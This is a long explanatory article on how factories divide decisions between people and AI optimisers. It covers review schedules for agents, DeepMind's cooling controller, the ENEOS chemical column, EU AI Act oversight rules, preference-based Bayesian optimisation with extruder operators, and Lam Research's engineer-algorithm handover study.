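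She can also review rules instead of cases. If the 300 proposals fall into 20 kinds, she has six minutes to review the rule for each kind, and her 20 decisions cover all 300 proposals. She won't see unusual cases individually, so the plant still needs the random checks. A screen that shows only what changed since the last similar job also helps. If it cuts each review to one minute, she can handle 120 proposals.

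Human review works only if proposals can wait for an answer. The plant has to choose what happens to each kind of proposal if nobody answers, and it should base that choice on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An unanswered order award can go ahead, but an unanswered request to run near the blockage limit should expire.

### Where to look during a long job

Sometimes a single agent works through one long job, such as planning a line changeover in ten steps, and a person can review its work only three times. Luo and Ding (2026) proved in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that, under certain assumptions, spacing the reviews evenly is not the best plan.

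In one model of review scheduling, an agent drifts further from what the person wants with each step since her last review, and a review corrects part of the error in the steps before it. Each review also takes more effort than the last, because there is more work to read. A good schedule minimises the remaining error plus the reading effort. If reading takes no effort, the gaps between reviews should be almost equal. If the effort rises along the job, each gap should be at least as long as the one before, so the reviews are concentrated near the beginning. If it rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start.

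To apply their formula to the changeover plan, suppose the expected error of a step grows by one unit for each step since the last review, and a review removes half of it. Let η (eta) be the effort of reading one step's work, measured in the same units, so a review after step 8 takes 8η.

| η | Best times for three reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | After steps 3, 6 and 9 |
| 0.6 | After steps 1, 4 and 8 |
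| 7 | After steps 1, 2 and 3 |

When η is 0.6, the best review schedule has a total cost of 19.3. Reviewing after steps 2, 5 and 8 brings the total to 19.5, while reviewing after steps 7, 8 and 9 brings it to 30.4. So a plant doesn't need to compute the optimum, but it should avoid the common habit of reviewing only when the plan is nearly finished.

Luo and Ding's experiments support this, although language models played both the human reviewer and the judge. Agents wrote 40 literature reviews and built 10 web pages in ten steps each. On the web pages, the average score out of 10 was 4.36 without review, 6.58 with three late reviews, 7.56 with evenly spaced ones and 7.74 with reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6. The last two scores are too close to tell apart, but the early schedule required a third less reading than the even one. On the literature reviews, the late and early schedules scored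 almost the same (5.05 and 5.06), and the late one again required far more reading. Early reviews thus mainly save the reviewer time.

The theory assumes that the agent can revise all its earlier work after each review, but a milling machine cannot put back metal it has removed. A plant should therefore place one review just before the first irreversible step, even if the formula would put it elsewhere, and use the formula to place the other reviews.

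### Two systems that moved from advice to control

Cooling a data centre resembles running a factory's utilities because pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to keep the servers within temperature limits on as little electricity as possible. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings, which the operators vetted and carried out themselves. DeepMind reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a test at a live data centre. The operators learned some new practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

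By 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that met the safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Each data centre's local control system checked the instructions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

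One decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. At three minutes each, an operator would spend more than 14 hours a day approving them, which partly explains the complaint. The four tests also suggest why direct control was defensible. The operators could write down most of what they knew as limits, and a bad setting was reversible if somebody noticed in time. They still defined the safety constraints, supervised the AI, and could switch from AI control to the ordinary automatic rules at any moment.

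DeepMind reported that savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, measured against the period before AI control. The lower savings without operators can't be attributed to their removal, because the baselines differ and the developers deliberately confined the controller to a narrower operating range. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% from a related controller at two outside facilities. The published figures for Google's own sites date from 2018, so they don't show how widely the controller runs there today.

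ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, had a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant that existing automation could not handle, so people controlled it by hand, according to an interview in Hydrocarbon Processing (2023). Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that the difficulty was keeping the liquid level stable, recovering waste heat and holding product quality at the same time.

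ENEOS Materials worked with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment, whose algorithm uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The team trained the algorithm on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers checked its actions for safety and energy benefit, and sent it back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain. Operators then reviewed its recommendations before it took control.

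The algorithm ran the column for 35 consecutive days in its first field test, and the plant said the burden on operators had fallen (Yokogawa, 2022). The test continued for almost a year. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the system. The companies credit it with eliminating off-specification product and cutting steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The system was still running in 2025, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes it as an ordinary part of operations.

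The companies reported the 40% figure, and Yokogawa sells the product. The figure is relative to manual operation of a column that was hard to control, so a plant whose existing automation works well should expect a smaller improvement. Still, a year of operation is much stronger evidence than most of this field has.

The order of the rollout is worth copying. Operators moved from doing the work, to judging recommendations, to no longer adjusting the column themselves, and each stage produced evidence for the next. The savings figures don't show whether the operators could still run the column by hand after several years without practice. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that operators can lose skills this way, and the ability to take over is worth little without those skills. A plant can maintain them by scheduling some hours of manual control, though this uses some extra steam.

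### What European law requires

European law covers fewer of these decisions than many designers assume. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts its main obligations on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 sets the rules for human oversight of those systems.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. They must also be able to guard against automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely, according to activeMind.legal. Under Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to competent people.

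Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. Its one strict approval rule requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification. A factory system at level 6 or 7 of the ten-level scale can comply if the overseer can intervene in practice.

One of the two ways a factory system can become high-risk is through its use. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses, including allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. Annex III would normally cover software that uses workers' behaviour or traits to choose who goes to the heavy-lifting station, and Article 14 applies to such software directly.

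An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this route for machinery. AI in a machine can still count as high-risk, but only a few of the Act's articles now apply to it, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including those on oversight, to the separate law on machinery.

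The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems that serve solely for performance optimisation, automation or non-safety quality control. The software that awards orders to A or B is plainly outside the definition. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so an optimiser that could push a machine into a dangerous state is harder to classify. Putting the limits in a separate program makes the machine safer and strengthens the argument that the optimiser is not a safety component.

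These are the dates after the amendments:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 14, for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in other regulated products; deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

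High-risk systems put on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly. Technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Designers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight to follow.

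The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes first and will matter more to most factories. It places duties on whoever makes the machine, several of which directly affect the operator's role. A machine designed to operate with some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate clearly to operators what it is going to do and why. It must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Designers must also reduce strain on the operator, and the principles they must consider include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". That last principle counts against having somebody watch a screen all shift in case the machine goes wrong.

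The manufacturer decides the safety limit in the table of five decisions, because it sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor the operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A product needs an outside assessment before sale if one of its safety functions relies on machine learning and can change its behaviour over time.

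For software that allocates tasks by personal traits, industriAll Europe's fear of weaker oversight looks misplaced, since Annex III of the AI Act still covers such software. For AI in a machine's safety system, the fear has some basis until August 2028. Until the new requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation guarantees an explanation and a means of correction, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 14 provisions on automation bias and on disregarding the system's output.

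Under the regulation, a company that makes a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer, and so does one that substantially modifies a machine. Substantial modifications include digital changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee, if they create a new hazard or increase a risk and therefore require certain new protective measures. Connecting a planning agent to the controls of an old press could qualify. If it did, the company would take on the manufacturer's duties, including the risk assessment.

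## Learning what operators prefer

Some decisions need a person because she knows something she cannot write down, such as how a good fibre feels. An algorithm can still search for settings she would like by learning from her judgements. Each answer guides the rest of the search, so the algorithm has to ask questions she can answer reliably.

### Why operators compare instead of scoring

An operator can say which of two samples she prefers without using a scale. The obvious alternative, scoring each sample out of ten, requires a stable scale, which people rarely have. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), scales differ between people even after careful training, and one person's scale can change from one day to the next. An operator who gives the first sample of the morning a 9 also has little room left if the next four are much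 better.

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested rating and comparison with people who judged computer-generated gestures. The judges agreed with each other more when comparing, and a comparison took 25 seconds on average, while a rating took 31. The rankings from the two methods matched only moderately, so the choice of method can change which option ranks first.

Comparisons also have a drawback, since "better" carries much less information than a measured number. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) finds that quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can be cheaper, while comparisons are far more effective at ranking the top contenders. A plant with many samples could therefore use ratings to discard the poor ones and comparisons to rank the rest. If an instrument measures the quality that matters, the plant should use the instrument instead.

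### Bayesian optimisation, with and without measurements

**Bayesian optimisation** is a search method for costly trials. It models the results so far and uses the model to pick the next trial. Its roots go back to 1964, and engineers first used it on robot hardware in 2007, to tune the way a robot walks, according to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They review 110 studies that used it on real machines. It works as a loop:

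1. The algorithm fits a model to the results so far. The usual model, a Gaussian process, gives every possible setting a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so the uncertainty is small near settings somebody has tried and large elsewhere.
2. A formula called the acquisition function scores the possible settings, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest score.
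3. Somebody runs the trial and measures the result.
4. The algorithm adds the result to its data and starts again.

One simple acquisition function adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a quality of 0.70 at 140 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.60 at 155 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The totals are 0.74 and 0.80, so the algorithm tries 155 °C. The predicted quality is higher at 140 °C, but a very high quality is more likely at 155 °C.

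In **preferential Bayesian optimisation**, a person's comparison replaces the measurement in step 3. The model therefore describes a **utility function**, a score of how much the person likes each solution, which nobody observes, including the person. The algorithm estimates this score from her answers. When she prefers the new sample, it raises the estimate around the new setting relative to the old one. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) treats each question as a duel between two settings and looks for the setting that would beat all the others.

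The units of a utility function are arbitrary. If every utility doubled, and the randomness in an operator's judgement doubled too, she would give the same answers. A utility of 0.8 therefore means nothing by itself, and only the differences between utilities, relative to her randomness, are meaningful. This causes little trouble with one operator but a lot with three.

### Better, worse or no difference

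Many preferential methods make the person choose a winner even when she cannot tell two samples apart. Erarslan and colleagues let the extruder operators answer "no difference" as well. In their model, *d* is the utility of the new sample minus the utility of the one before. The operator perceives each sample with some random error of size σ (sigma), so she perceives a noisy version of *d*. If this noisy difference is above a threshold γ (gamma), she answers "better". If it is below −γ, she answers "worse", and anything in between gets "no difference". The probabilities are:

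P(better) = Φ((*d* − γ) / (√2 σ))

P(no difference) = Φ((γ − *d*) / (√2 σ)) − Φ((−γ − *d*) / (√2 σ))

P(worse) = Φ((−*d* − γ) / (√2 σ))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The √2 appears because she perceives two samples, each with its own error.

Suppose a new sample is better by 0.06, on a scale where the worst possible sample has utility 0 and the best has 1. If γ is 0.04 and σ is 0.05, then √2 σ is 0.0707. The probability of "better" is Φ(0.02 / 0.0707) = Φ(0.28), or about 61%. The probability of "worse" is Φ(−0.10 / 0.0707) = Φ(−1.41), or about 8%. The remaining 31% is the probability of "no difference".

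If the operator had to choose one of the two samples (γ = 0), she would pick the worse one 20% of the time. Allowing the third answer removes more than half of these errors, but she also picks the better sample less often, 61% of the time instead of 80%.

A single answer changes the model's estimates only a little, so the algorithm needs many answers and has to choose its questions well. Suppose that before the answer, the new sample was equally likely to be better by 0.06, equal, or worse by 0.06. If the operator answers "better", the probability that it is better rises from 33% to 63%. If the operator answers "no difference", the probability that the two are equal rises only to 41%.

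Erarslan and colleagues' algorithm learns almost nothing from a question whose answer it can already predict. If the new sample were better by 0.20, for example, the operator would say so about 99% of the time. The algorithm also learns little if the samples are almost identical, because her answer would be mostly chance. It picks the setting for which her answer should reveal most about the highest achievable utility, so it tends to favour settings whose difference from the previous sample is close to γ. It estimates γ from the answers as it goes. It keeps σ fixed because the units are arbitrary, and in simulations a σ four times too large or too small made little difference.

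### Why each sample meets only the one before it

Operators at the extruder have to judge each sample while it is warm. When a new sample is ready, only the previous one is still warm, and older ones would have to be reheated. So operators compare each new sample only with the one before it.

A more general reason is the time trials take. Suppose producing a sample takes time *p* and one comparison takes time *e*. The table shows what an operator gets from four hours if *p* and *e* are both 8 minutes.

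| Method | Cost of a round | New samples | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two new samples and compare them | 2*p* + *e* | 20 | 10 |
| Make one and compare it with the previous one | *p* + *e* | 15 | 15 |
| Make one and compare it with the last five | *p* + 5*e* | 5 | 25 |

Erarslan and colleagues simulated all three comparison methods with the same basic algorithm on seven mathematical test functions. When production and comparison cost the same, comparing each sample with the previous one found the best setting on five functions, tied on one and was a close second on the other. When only comparisons had a cost, making two new samples was usually best. When only production had a cost, comparing each sample with the last five was best on all seven. A 3D-printed part takes hours to make and does not spoil, so it should be compared with several earlier parts, whereas a strand of warm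 protein can be compared with only one.

The new sample always comes second, and the model does not account for tasting order. If an operator tends to favour the last sample she tried, the algorithm will wrongly rate the new settings as better. The simulations do not cover this bias. The model also assumes that the same settings always give the same product, which would be false if the batch of pea protein changed.

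Comparing one moment with the next also suits processes that never stop. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, designed a controller for systems such as a building's heating. It makes small random changes to the settings, asks the person to compare two consecutive moments, and infers which direction of change they prefer. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the controller reaches the best point without making the process unstable, and checked this in numerical experiments.

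### The food-extrusion test

Erarslan and colleagues tested their method at VTT, a Finnish research centre, with three operators whose experience ranged from novice to expert. All three used the same mixture, half pea protein isolate and half hemp protein concentrate, and each completed 30 rounds alone.

The first 15 rounds used a fixed set of settings spread across the whole range. A fourth operator had made these 15 samples once and frozen them. Each of the three operators received reheated pieces and compared each sample with the previous one, which gave the algorithm its first answers. The algorithm chose the settings in the other 15 rounds, and when to make this switch is itself a design decision. In rounds 25 and 30, the algorithm proposed its best guess so far instead of choosing an informative sample.

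One operator preferred a balance of temperature and water, another found two quite different settings acceptable, and the third strongly favoured a lot of water within a particular range of temperatures. Each answered "no difference" two to four times, and the algorithm learned thresholds of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05.

All three were satisfied and judged their final sample good enough for the next stage of research, which relies on instruments and a trained panel instead. Each then tried one to four times to beat it using their own methods, but none preferred their own result to the algorithm's.

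This is encouraging, but nobody searched by hand, with another algorithm or at random under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show that this method found a better product or found it sooner. There was also no objective score. Manual searches for a new mixture can take a full working day. The method's 15 rounds, each with 5 to 10 minutes of production and about as much judging, take up to five hours, not counting the time to prepare the 15 samples.

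The manual attempts are also weak evidence. One to four tries is very few among thousands of possible settings, and the operators made them at the end of a long session. They also knew which sample the algorithm had recommended, and one of the researchers recorded their verdicts. Nobody ran the same search twice, so the three final settings may differ partly by chance rather than taste. Erarslan and colleagues present the test only as a demonstration that the method is practical. The test does support that claim, since a novice and an expert both reached a usable product by answering a simple question, although the novice had technical help with the machine.

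### What the simulations add

Simulations can provide an objective score, which the extruder could not. Erarslan and colleagues used the seven test functions, scaled from 0 to 1, as hidden utilities and had a program answer in place of the operator, with γ set to 0.04. They gave each method 30 rounds and repeated every search 30 times.

On the Branin function, the new method's final recommendation fell short of the best possible utility by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.034 for EUBO, a leading method that assumes every comparison has a winner. The new method's model also ranked 90% of random pairs of settings correctly, against 69% for EUBO. The new method had the lowest average error on all seven functions, and its advantage was statistically significant on six.

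The gain comes largely from the third answer, "no difference". With γ fixed at zero and everything else unchanged, the error on Branin rose to 0.031. Recording "no difference" but choosing trials by a standard formula also gave higher errors, of about 0.04 to 0.05.

EUBO did better than the new method when the simulated person could always tell two samples apart, but the new method did better once roughly one random pair in ten was too similar to distinguish. The real operators answered "no difference" in roughly 7% to 14% of their comparisons, so the benefit at the extruder may have been modest. These percentages are only loosely comparable with the simulated rate, though, because the algorithm picked the pairs in half of the operators' rounds.

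The simulated person also behaved exactly as the new method's model assumes. Whenever she could not tell two samples apart, the rival methods received a random answer. Random answers reasonably represent someone who guesses when forced to choose, but real operators may be more consistent, for example by sticking with the setting they know.

### Adding sensor data to comparisons

An operator's opinion of a sample is usually related to quantities that a plant can measure, such as tearing force. A method that ignores those measurements wastes the operator's time, because she has to supply information the sensors already provide.

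*Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2025) extends GLISp, a preference method that fits a smooth curve to a person's answers without modelling probabilities. It adds a rough formula for the person's preference, a weighted sum of measured quantities. For the comfort of a car's suspension, these were the car's vertical acceleration and pitching over a bump. The algorithm learns the weights and is penalized when its estimate of the preference strays far from the formula. To set the strength of the penalty, it regularly hides some of the answers and checks which strength predicts them best. The penalty should therefore shrink if the sensor measurements are a poor guide to the person's preference.

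On a test problem with seven variables, the error after eight rounds was about 0.45 with the formula and 2.82 without it. By the last round the errors were 0.28 and 1.90. The new method also did better on the suspension test. But these tests were very easy for the method, because a program played the person and made no mistakes, and the formula had the same form as the program's hidden preference. If a real operator's taste depends on something the sensors miss, the formula is wrong from the start.

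Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, combine a person's comparisons with a simulation that is easy to run. In one version, they model the person's utility as a multiple of the simulation's score plus a correction, and learn both from the comparisons. They used this to tune how an automated car plans its path, in work that Volkswagen funded. They report that it significantly reduced the number of experiments with a person and still adapted the driving style to individual taste. This approach is attractive for a factory with a digital twin, since the twin can eliminate most poor settings before an operator has to judge any.

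Neither team tested its method in a factory. EIT Manufacturing's *Human-Centric Preference-based Optimisation* describes a project closer to the shop floor, a tool that lets operators tune processes without programming. One of the tool's algorithms uses only comparisons, and another also uses measurements. The intended uses include industrial CT scans, which show the inside of a part, and 3D printing combined with later processing. One of the partners is SUPSI, the Swiss university where a co-inventor of GLISp works. The project description lists expected savings in set-up time, energy and materials but no measured results.

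### Whose preference counts

The extruder operators ended at three settings, but a production line normally runs at one. Averaging the settings is risky. One operator liked two quite different settings, and a point halfway between two good settings may not be good.

Voting seems fairer, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three operators rank settings X, Y and Z like this:

| Operator | Best | Middle | Worst |
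|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose three operators are choosing between settings X, Y and Z. Operators 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, operators 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and operators 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each setting loses to another by two votes to one, although every operator has a consistent ranking. If the plant compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, the result is Z. If it starts with Y and Z, the result is X. The setting that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons determines the result.

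A setting that beats every other in head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) confirms that there may not be one. An algorithm that pools several operators' answers as if they came from one person could therefore search for a winner that does not exist.

"Best" can be defined in other ways. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) picks the option that beats the most others, whereas the Borda rule picks the one with the highest average share of the votes. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that the Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner, because one option may narrowly beat every rival while another loses narrowly to it and beats the rest by a wide margin. Neither rule settles the choice for the three operators, because each setting beats one rival and averages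 half the votes. The von Neumann winner, another rule, would have them choose a setting at random.

Group-preference methods avoid circular rankings by using more than votes. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate utility function for each person and combines them into one score. Scores are numbers, so the resulting ranking can't be circular. A parameter ρ (rho) sets how much the least satisfied person counts. For each setting, the lowest utility gets a weight of 1, the next lowest ρ, the one after that ρ², and so on. The method then divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights.

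Suppose a hot setting has utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for the three operators, and a mild one has 0.6 for everybody. With ρ = 1, the score is the plain average, and the hot setting is ahead by 0.63 to 0.60. With ρ = 0.5, the mild setting is ahead by 0.60 to 0.47. The two settings tie when ρ is about 0.87. As with the weight λ in the bidding software, somebody has to set ρ in advance. Adachi and colleagues assign this to a "facilitator", and note that economists have proved that no way of combining preferences meets every reasonable condition at once.

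The method also assumes that a score of 0.6 reflects the same strength of preference in every person. Comparisons cannot establish this, because they show only differences between options, relative to how randomly that person answers. An expert who answers consistently will seem to have strong preferences, and a novice who wavers will seem to have weak ones, so a plain average gives the expert more weight. Protecting the least satisfied person is harder still, because it requires knowing where each person's scale begins. Comparisons never show that, so it has to come from the model's assumptions.

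Colleagues also influence each other. Adachi and colleagues proved that, unless everyone already agrees on the best option, no way of combining openly expressed preferences is immune to every pattern of influence. In their example, a follower gives more weight to an influencer's utility than to his own. This moves the group's apparent best choice from 0.82 to 0.38 on a scale of options, and the true best choice is no longer even among the reasonable compromises.

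One way to correct for operators' influence on one another's votes is to collect many public votes, which are easy to get, and a few private ones, such as one-to-one interviews. An algorithm compares the two to estimate who influences whom, corrects the public votes and gradually stops collecting private ones. It did better than simpler versions of itself on ten tasks, including thermal comfort and energy trading. It assumes that the pattern of influence stays the same, and it treats influence as something to remove, although a novice may be right to listen when an expert explains why a sample is too gummy. Most plants can get much of the benefit by having operators write down their answers before discussing them.

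The method in Wolfert's *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) requires more from people at the outset. Each person states a preference curve for the outcomes she cares about, along with weights, and the software calculates the one solution with the highest combined preference. The group doesn't have to haggle over a long list of alternatives, and it can see disagreements where one person's curve rises and another's falls. But people must be able to draw such a curve, which an operator judging fibres by feel cannot do, and they must agree on how much each person's curve counts. Wolfert applied the method to a marine installation and to the allocation of vessels, where people have numbers to reason about.

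A plant has to combine operators' preferences only when one choice must suit everybody at once, such as the speed of a shared line or a production schedule. When operators differ on how a machine should feel to run, the software can often store a setting for each of them and load it when the shift changes. Operators who judge how a product should taste are standing in for customers, so a tasting panel is a better authority than an average of three operators' preferences.

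### Preferences that move and answers that depend on the screen

All of these methods search for a fixed target. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) explains that standard Bayesian optimisation assumes the objective stays the same throughout the search. Preferential methods usually assume the same about a person's taste. But an operator learns what the machine can do during the search, and after twenty samples she may want something she did not know was possible. At the extruder, the first 15 samples were reheated and the rest were fresh, which could also have changed her standard halfway through.

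One remedy is a sliding window, in which the model uses only the most recent results. This helps it follow changes in preference but discards evidence that was hard to collect. With 29 answers in total, a window of 15 would discard almost half. Even a method built to adapt will lag behind a change. *PREFER* (2026), a system that learns what readers want in summaries of product reviews, was tested on a simulated user whose interest moved from one topic to another. Its estimates followed with a lag, and one of the two versions recovered only weakly.

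A plant can check whether an operator's preferences have shifted by repeating an early comparison near the end, and it should pick one with a clear winner. With a difference of 0.06 between the options and the values of γ and σ used earlier, an operator whose preferences had not changed would still give a different answer the second time in about 52% of cases. With a difference of 0.20, she would do so in only about 2%, so a changed answer would suggest that her preferences had shifted.

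The interface people use to answer also affects the result. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of answering, in a study they wrote up in 2022. They analysed answers from 360 online participants, who steered an algorithm towards a good summary of a news article or good colours for a photograph. Some rated one result at a time, some compared two, and others rated or ranked a whole list.

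People who rated single results needed more rounds than people who compared two. Lists took longer per round than pairs, but no longer per item. When a ranking did not allow ties, people ticked "I don't know" more often, so some were probably using it to mean "equal". Ou and colleagues recommend a list that lets people set the distance between items and allows ties. This design did best on the photographs, but on the news summaries its advantage over the other lists was not statistically significant. The interfaces also needed different algorithms, so differences in the results may not come from the interface alone.

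A list of five samples would be useless at the extruder because four of them would be cold. It could work well for CT scans or photographs of welds, which don't change over time.

Operators should have separate buttons for "no difference", which is evidence that two utilities are close, and "I don't know", which is not evidence about either utility. The extruder operators had no "I don't know" button, so when two samples were bad in different ways and an operator could not choose, the algorithm treated them as about equal in utility. Even a single operator's answers can be circular. She might prefer A to B for its fibres, B to C for its toughness and C to A because it is less gummy. No single utility function can represent that, so the model treats it as noise.

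The wording of the question matters at least as much as the layout. To make the search account for the work as well as the product, a designer can also ask operators after each run which of two settings they would rather run for a whole shift.

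## Dividing a search between an expert and an algorithm

At the extruder, only the operator could tell whether a sample was good, so she had to stay in the search to the end. Many factory searches have a target that instruments can measure, such as the depth of a hole or the strength of a chip. These searches don't need a person to judge the results, which leaves the question of who should choose each trial. An expert can choose the first trials and then hand over to an algorithm at the **transfer point**. The timing of this handover can determine whether the arrangement saves or wastes money.

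### The Lam Research game

The best-known test comes from Lam Research, an American maker of machines for chip factories. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) turned a development job into a game. The job was to etch a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. A player chose a recipe of 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. A simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole, and the player won when all six were within their limits. About one random recipe in 35,000 would have won.

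Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine, however many recipes it contained. The researchers estimated these prices from real costs.

The nine players were three senior process engineers with more than seven years of experience, three junior engineers with less than one year, and three novices. The engineers made quick progress at first, then struggled for a long time to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000.

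The researchers then ran three algorithms 100 times each. All three were versions of Bayesian optimisation and started with no information about plasma etching. Each run began with 32 random recipes, after which the algorithm chose one recipe at a time. The researchers stopped a run once it had cost as much as the best engineer's search. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target before that point, 11 of them with the same algorithm. One run that they allowed to continue reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

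Next, the researchers replaced the random start with the best engineer's own trials. They tested five transfer points, A to E. At each one, the algorithm received the engineer's trials up to that point and a narrower range of settings that the engineer had chosen, then continued without the engineer. At point A, the earliest, the three algorithms beat the engineer's cost in 20%, 43% and 42% of runs, so a handover that early was more likely to raise the cost than lower it. All three did best at point C, where the strongest algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000. The cost rose again with later handovers.

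### What a trial costs

The engineers submitted four recipes per batch on average. A batch of four costs $5,000, or $1,250 a recipe. At that rate, $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches. The algorithm's single recipes cost $2,000 each, so the same money buys only 52. An algorithm that needs as many recipes as the engineers therefore costs 60% more. It breaks even if it needs five recipes for every eight the engineers need.

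The break-even share depends on the price of a batch. If a recipe costs *r* and a batch adds *b*, the share is

(*r* + *b*/4) / (*r* + *b*)

At Lam's prices this is 0.625. It would be 1 if batches added no cost, and 0.375 if each batch added $5,000. A plant with expensive set-ups should therefore let the algorithm propose several recipes at a time, although recipes in the same batch can't build on each other's results.

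The engineer's narrower range made a winning recipe much easier to find. Fifty-two random recipes from the whole space would include a winner less than 0.2% of the time. Within the engineer's range, each random recipe had a 0.27% chance of winning, so 52 of them would include a winner about 13% of the time. Random guessing within that range would therefore have beaten the engineer slightly more often than the best algorithm did when it searched the whole space (11%). An expert can write a list of sensible limits in perhaps an hour, and here it helped about as much as the choice of algorithm. The algorithms did best when they also had the engineer's trial data.

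### Both sides of the V

Plotted against the amount of expert data, the total cost forms a V. The table shows why, with invented numbers at Lam's prices.

| Batches of four by the engineer | Engineer's cost | Recipes the algorithm then needs | Algorithm's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | 50 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | 25 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 6 | $30,000 | 12 | $24,000 | $54,000 |
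| 8 | $40,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | 9 | $18,000 | $68,000 |

One more batch from the engineer costs $5,000, as much as two and a half of the algorithm's recipes, so it is worth running only if it saves the algorithm at least three. Batches on the left side of the V save that many because the engineer steers the search away from hopeless regions that the algorithm would otherwise have to explore. On the right side, the engineer is fine-tuning, where settings interact and intuition is a poor guide, so the extra data help the algorithm too little to justify their cost.

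Kanarik and colleagues expect this pattern wherever data are expensive and tolerances tight. With looser targets, the engineer could finish before intuition stopped helping, so the right side of the curve might not appear. When a plant only has to retune a known process, for example to move it to a second machine of the same type, the right side might make up most of the curve, and the algorithm should take over almost at once. With more settings to explore, the best transfer point would come later.

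### How far the result carries

The $105,000 benchmark is the best score among six engineers, from one person playing once, while the algorithms' figures are medians over 100 runs. Most plants don't have an engineer that good to start the search. The saving also depended on which person the researchers paired with which algorithm, although the V appeared with other players too.

The game also covered a single etching step in a simulator. Co-author Richard Gottscho, in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, grants that the virtual environment "is not precisely predictive". It was good enough for its purpose of comparing players, but the cost of a real recipe could differ a good deal. Real machines drift and real wafers vary, and Kanarik and colleagues list process noise and drift among the factors that might move the transfer point.

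The main difficulty in copying the method is that the researchers found point C only afterwards, by trying five handovers 100 times each, while a plant gets one try. Kanarik and colleagues say they don't know how to identify the point in advance. Their results do suggest a signal, because the right side of the V overlapped with the fine-tuning stage. A plant could track how many measurements are within limits after each batch and hand over when two or three batches in a row bring little improvement. The researchers didn't test this rule, and it would probably trigger somewhat late.

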